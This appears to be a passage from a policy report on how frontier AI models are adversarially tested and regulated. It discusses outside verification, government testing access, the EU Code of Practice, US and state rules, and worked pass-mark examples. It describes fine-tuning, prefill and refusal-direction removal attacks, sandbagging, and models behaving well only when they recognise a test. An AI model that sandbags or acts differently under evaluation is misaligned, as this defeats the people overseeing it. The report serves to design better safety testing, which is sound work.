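Outside checks on a company's internal tests can be very limited. OpenAI once told METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than nothing, but it doesn't let METR judge how good the internal tests were. Under the most open arrangement Charnock and colleagues describe, outsiders would see full reports and transcripts.

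Outsiders could also choose some of the attacks in advance and rerun a random sample. Suppose a developer misreports 5 of 100 runs and the outsiders repeat 20. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the five is:

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

Reruns can catch false reports but not weak attacks. If a developer tries one poorly chosen steering direction and the model keeps refusing, outsiders who repeat the test will get the same result. This is a serious gap, because many defences described earlier passed their developers' tests but failed when other researchers used stronger attacks.

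Outsiders could measure the strength of an attack by giving the developer's team a model with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models described earlier. If the team recovers only 20% of the ability, its results on other models deserve little confidence. The outsiders should also be free to propose new attacks after seeing the first results. With these safeguards, the compromise would be a reasonable substitute for direct access in most cases, but it would still rely on the developer to run the new attacks properly.

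### What government testers get

Government institutes have had better access than most outsiders. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying it deliberately disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters in the tests that led to the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and what weaknesses they are known to have.

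There is much less evidence of access to the models' internals. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information and could have missed a confidential test.

This access is mostly voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive describes CAISI's evaluations under the arrangement announced in 2026 as voluntary, and adds that it was unclear what standards the agency would use. In Britain, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on their goodwill.

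In September 2026, the White House interfered with that arrangement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies are American.

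Even a rule about which institute tests first can prevent the other from testing a model before release. If a developer allows one week for outside testing and the US agencies go first and use all of it, AISI gets the model only after release.

The US soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that American developers can again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. On 2 December, AISI published findings from its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

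In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to contribute to industry standards. It isn't asking for the power to impose requirements on developers. For now, if a developer offers only a few days of prompt access, AISI can ask for more but cannot require it.

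## What do laws and standards ask for?

Of the main rules in Europe, the United States and Britain, only the EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test their models adversarially. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply and specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their own safety procedures. A US federal scheme that began with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to submit models for testing. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

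| Rule | Does it bind developers? | White-box methods | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Requires adversarial testing but names no methods | No exemption if the model poses systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Only those that sign it | Names fine-tuning, activations and gradients | Safeguards must suit the way the model is released |
| US executive order | No | Names none | No separate treatment |
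| California's SB 53 | Yes | Names none | No separate treatment |

None of the four gives a public score that a model must reach.

### The EU's Act and Code

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a large effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

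The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. It is still the most specific of these texts about testing. Its appendix on evaluations, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks developers to do four things:

- They must bring out what the model can do at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and reduce the risk that the model is sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning among the possible methods.
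- They must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, "e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking". The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be.
- They must give testers adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, token scores and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They must bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and give them adequate access, time and resources too.

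The first duty matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that tests only with prompts cannot match what misusers can do by fine-tuning their copies. The Code does not explicitly require developers to test with malicious fine-tuning, but the developer of a dangerous open-weight model probably could not comply without it.

The requirements for closed models are less clear. If outsiders can only send prompts, a developer could argue that prompt testing already matches what they can do. The duty to guard against sandbagging suggests using fine-tuning or steering, but the words "as appropriate" leave the developer a lot of room to choose other methods.

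Developers can skip outside evaluation if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on simple benchmarks and raises no materially different risk scenario. A developer could hardly use a closed model as the comparison for an open-weight one, because publishing the weights creates new ways to misuse the model.

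The Code by Samwald and colleagues also requires outside access after release. Independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to that version's written reasoning, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This part of the Code does not mention activations or gradients, so evaluators of a closed model may still be unable to steer it.

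Under the Code, each company defines its own measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin and releases the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities and for people getting around its safeguards. Because each sets its own tiers, two companies could run the same fine-tuning attack, get the same score and reach opposite decisions. The EU's AI Office can at least compare their reasoning, since each company must send it a report that describes how the testers elicited the model's abilities, compares the risk with and without safeguards, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

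### The US federal scheme

The White House's order, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns only hacking ability, so it would not by itself lead anyone to test for biological misuse. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark, which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model, and it does not direct the government's testers to fine-tune or steer models.

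The detailed framework might contain more information. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported its completion in August. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) described it as still unpublished. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the tests include white-box attacks, or even which models they cover. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

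The US also has draft guidance on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which is mainly for developers and has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. NIST took comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. Even a final version would only be guidance, so it would not oblige developers to run any attack.

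### State laws

California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force and was written to take effect on 1 January 2027.

This approach could make white-box testing enforceable, but only if a company commits to it first. If its published procedures promise a fine-tuning attack before every open-weight release, the state can ask whether the company ran one, but a company that promises only prompt tests can comply by running those. The level of detail California requires in these procedures is therefore important, and Ziosi lists it among the choices the state still has to make.

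### Britain and voluntary standards

Britain has no equivalent law. AISI published its statement on technical practice on 12 October 2026. AISI hopes to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards. The statement is not binding, but regulators or customers could eventually require compliance with the specific terms of a formal standard.

Some members of Parliament want British law to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in the law. It also calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible release, a term that fits publishing model weights better than launching an online service.

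Voluntary access has still been useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Access may also get deeper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that these assessments run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly. They would mainly cover how companies use and control their models internally, but the evaluators would also be well placed to check a company's white-box tests.

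### What a testable requirement has to specify

"State-of-the-art" testing is a reasonable legal standard, but two competent teams can interpret it very differently. For an inspector to check compliance, the requirement would have to specify seven things.

The threat model comes first because most of the other choices depend on it. The Code's rules on weight theft describe one kind of thief as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code has no comparable description of someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it. A rule on tampering could follow the same format and state the attacker's skill, money, time and data.

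The rule would then name the kinds of attack to run. It should require several, because a defence that survives fine-tuning may fail when someone edits a few weights or supplies the first words of the model's answer. It should leave the exact settings to the testers.

The compute and data budget determines what a pass means. Surviving 16 gradient steps is a much weaker result than surviving 10,000. The budget should include reruns and failed attempts.

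The remaining choices concern the result:

- The permitted loss of general ability, such as the 10% limit in TamperBench, excludes attacks that leave the model useless.
- The measure should usually be what the altered model can do in a dangerous subject. Whether it still refuses matters much less once someone can remove the refusals.
- The pass mark needs an allowance for measurement error, and a reason for choosing that number.
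- The rule also has to say which changes require a new test.

### An example for an open-weight model

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The rule describes the attacker as a small group that can't train its own model but has public data, three months and $100,000 for computing. The testers prefill the start of the model's answer, remove the refusal direction from the weights, and run three fine-tuning attacks: one on harmful requests and answers, one on harmless text and one on biology papers. At $3 per chip-hour, the budget buys about 33,000 chip-hours, enough for 65 fine-tuning runs if each uses 64 chips for eight hours. The testers can try 20 settings for each fine-tuning attack and use the last five runs to repeat the best one.

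They discard any version that has lost more than 10% of its general ability. They give the most dangerous remaining version a search tool and relevant documents, then test it on laboratory problems that they didn't use to choose the attack. Experts have set the limit at 50%, the level at which they think the model would give a novice serious help. The model passes if:

score + 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) / *n*) < limit

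Here *n* is the number of problems, and the second term allows for chance, with about 95% confidence. If the model solves 46% of 200 problems, the left side is about 52%, which is above the 50% limit, so it fails. If it solves 46% of 1,000 problems, the left side is about 49%, so it passes. If a rule set the limit at 50% without fixing the number of problems, the result in cases like this would depend on the size of the test.

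The developer would test again before publishing new weights. Because it can't undo a release, the experts have to set the limit low enough to account for better attacks in the future.

### An example for a closed model

Suppose the same developer offers another model only through an API, with filters and no fine-tuning service. Users can't tamper with this model, so blocking its release just because the testers removed its refusals would make little sense. White-box results can instead determine how strong the other safeguards must be.

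The testers first fine-tune the model on worked examples to bring out any hidden ability in biology. If the model exceeds the 50% limit, the developer must use its stronger filters. A separate team then attacks the complete product with prompts for 500 hours. The product passes if the team finds no reusable method that gets useful answers to more than 5% of a set of dangerous questions.

The testers also check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They run honeypots once while suppressing test awareness and once with random steering as a control. If the model misbehaves in 6% of honeypots with test awareness suppressed and 1% with random steering, the strength of the evidence depends on the sample size. With 400 honeypots in each set, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 1.3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 in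 each set, the standard error is about 2.6 points and the result is borderline. If the difference is clear, the rule could prevent the developer from relying on the original clean score until it has investigated further, without automatically failing the model.

The developer would test again if it changed the model, loosened the filters, let users write the start of an answer or added a fine-tuning service. Testers would also have to attack the model through any new fine-tuning service. If the developer also wanted to limit the damage from stolen weights, it would need to run the open-weight test.

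### Would a strict test ban open models?

A tampering test could prevent open-weight releases if it required refusals to survive tampering. If the highest permitted StrongREJECT score after tampering were 0.5, developers could release none of the 21 models in TamperBench, including those too weak to help much with anything dangerous. Such a rule would also harm safety research, since nearly all the tampering experiments described earlier used open-weight models.

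A limit on dangerous ability avoids most of this problem. A small model that knows little about biological weapons would meet the limit even if someone could remove all its refusals. Developers of more capable models could try two options the Code mentions: filtering the training data, or offering the model through an API first while they learn more about the risk.

This reply only partly answers the objection. As open models improve, more of them will exceed any fixed limit, and filtering may not bring them back below it. If it doesn't, the rule would prevent their open release. That is defensible if the limit marks a serious danger, but much harder to defend if regulators choose the number casually.

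Supporters of open models can also argue that these models should be compared with what is already available. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, quotes US government advice against restrictions on open models that are "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with similar benefits and risks. But under a rule based only on added risk, many small increases could add up, as described earlier. A better rule would combine a fixed limit with a narrow exception for models that, after the same attacks, are barely more dangerous than those already available.

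### Training to the test

If a regulator publishes a fixed list of attacks, developers can train their models to resist the attacks on that list. This is a realistic concern because some defences have failed once other researchers changed the attack. A fixed list also goes out of date. The Code avoids both problems by asking for state-of-the-art methods, but this makes compliance harder to judge.

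The US benchmark is classified, so developers probably can't train for it, but outside experts can't check it for mistakes either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money.

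Regulators could publish the threat model, budget, measure and pass mark, but keep some of the attacks and questions private. The published attacks would be a minimum, and outside testers would add others they chose. If a model resisted nearly all the published attacks but few of the private ones, that would be good evidence that its developer had trained it specifically to resist the published ones. Regulators could publish the private attacks when they replaced them, so that other researchers could check the earlier verdicts.

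These tests would need a maintainer, such as the international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the EU, Britain and the US. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance on evaluation in July 2026. Shared tests would also save developers from satisfying a different set in each country.

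### The cost to small developers

A fixed-price test takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The $100,000 for computing in the open-weight example would add 0.1% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 10% to the cost of a $1 million one. Small companies are also less likely to employ people who can run the attacks well, and they may have less say in the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the US framework.

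The EU's threshold already excludes most small developers. If a chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, then 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours, or $21 million at $3 an hour. The same $100,000 would add about 0.5% to that. Skilled staff would add to the cost, and cheaper computing will bring smaller companies over the threshold. The leaders of the Code's drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They recommended updating the threshold or taking capability into account.

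The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Regulators could reduce the cost further by supplying tested attack code and paying for shared computing. They could also start with a cheap screening test, such as a prefill followed by questions on dangerous subjects, and require the full set of attacks only if the model scored near the limit.

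Small developers shouldn't get a more lenient pass mark, because a dangerous model can do just as much harm if it comes from a company with 20 employees. If the company can't afford the full test, public funding for testing is better than an exemption.
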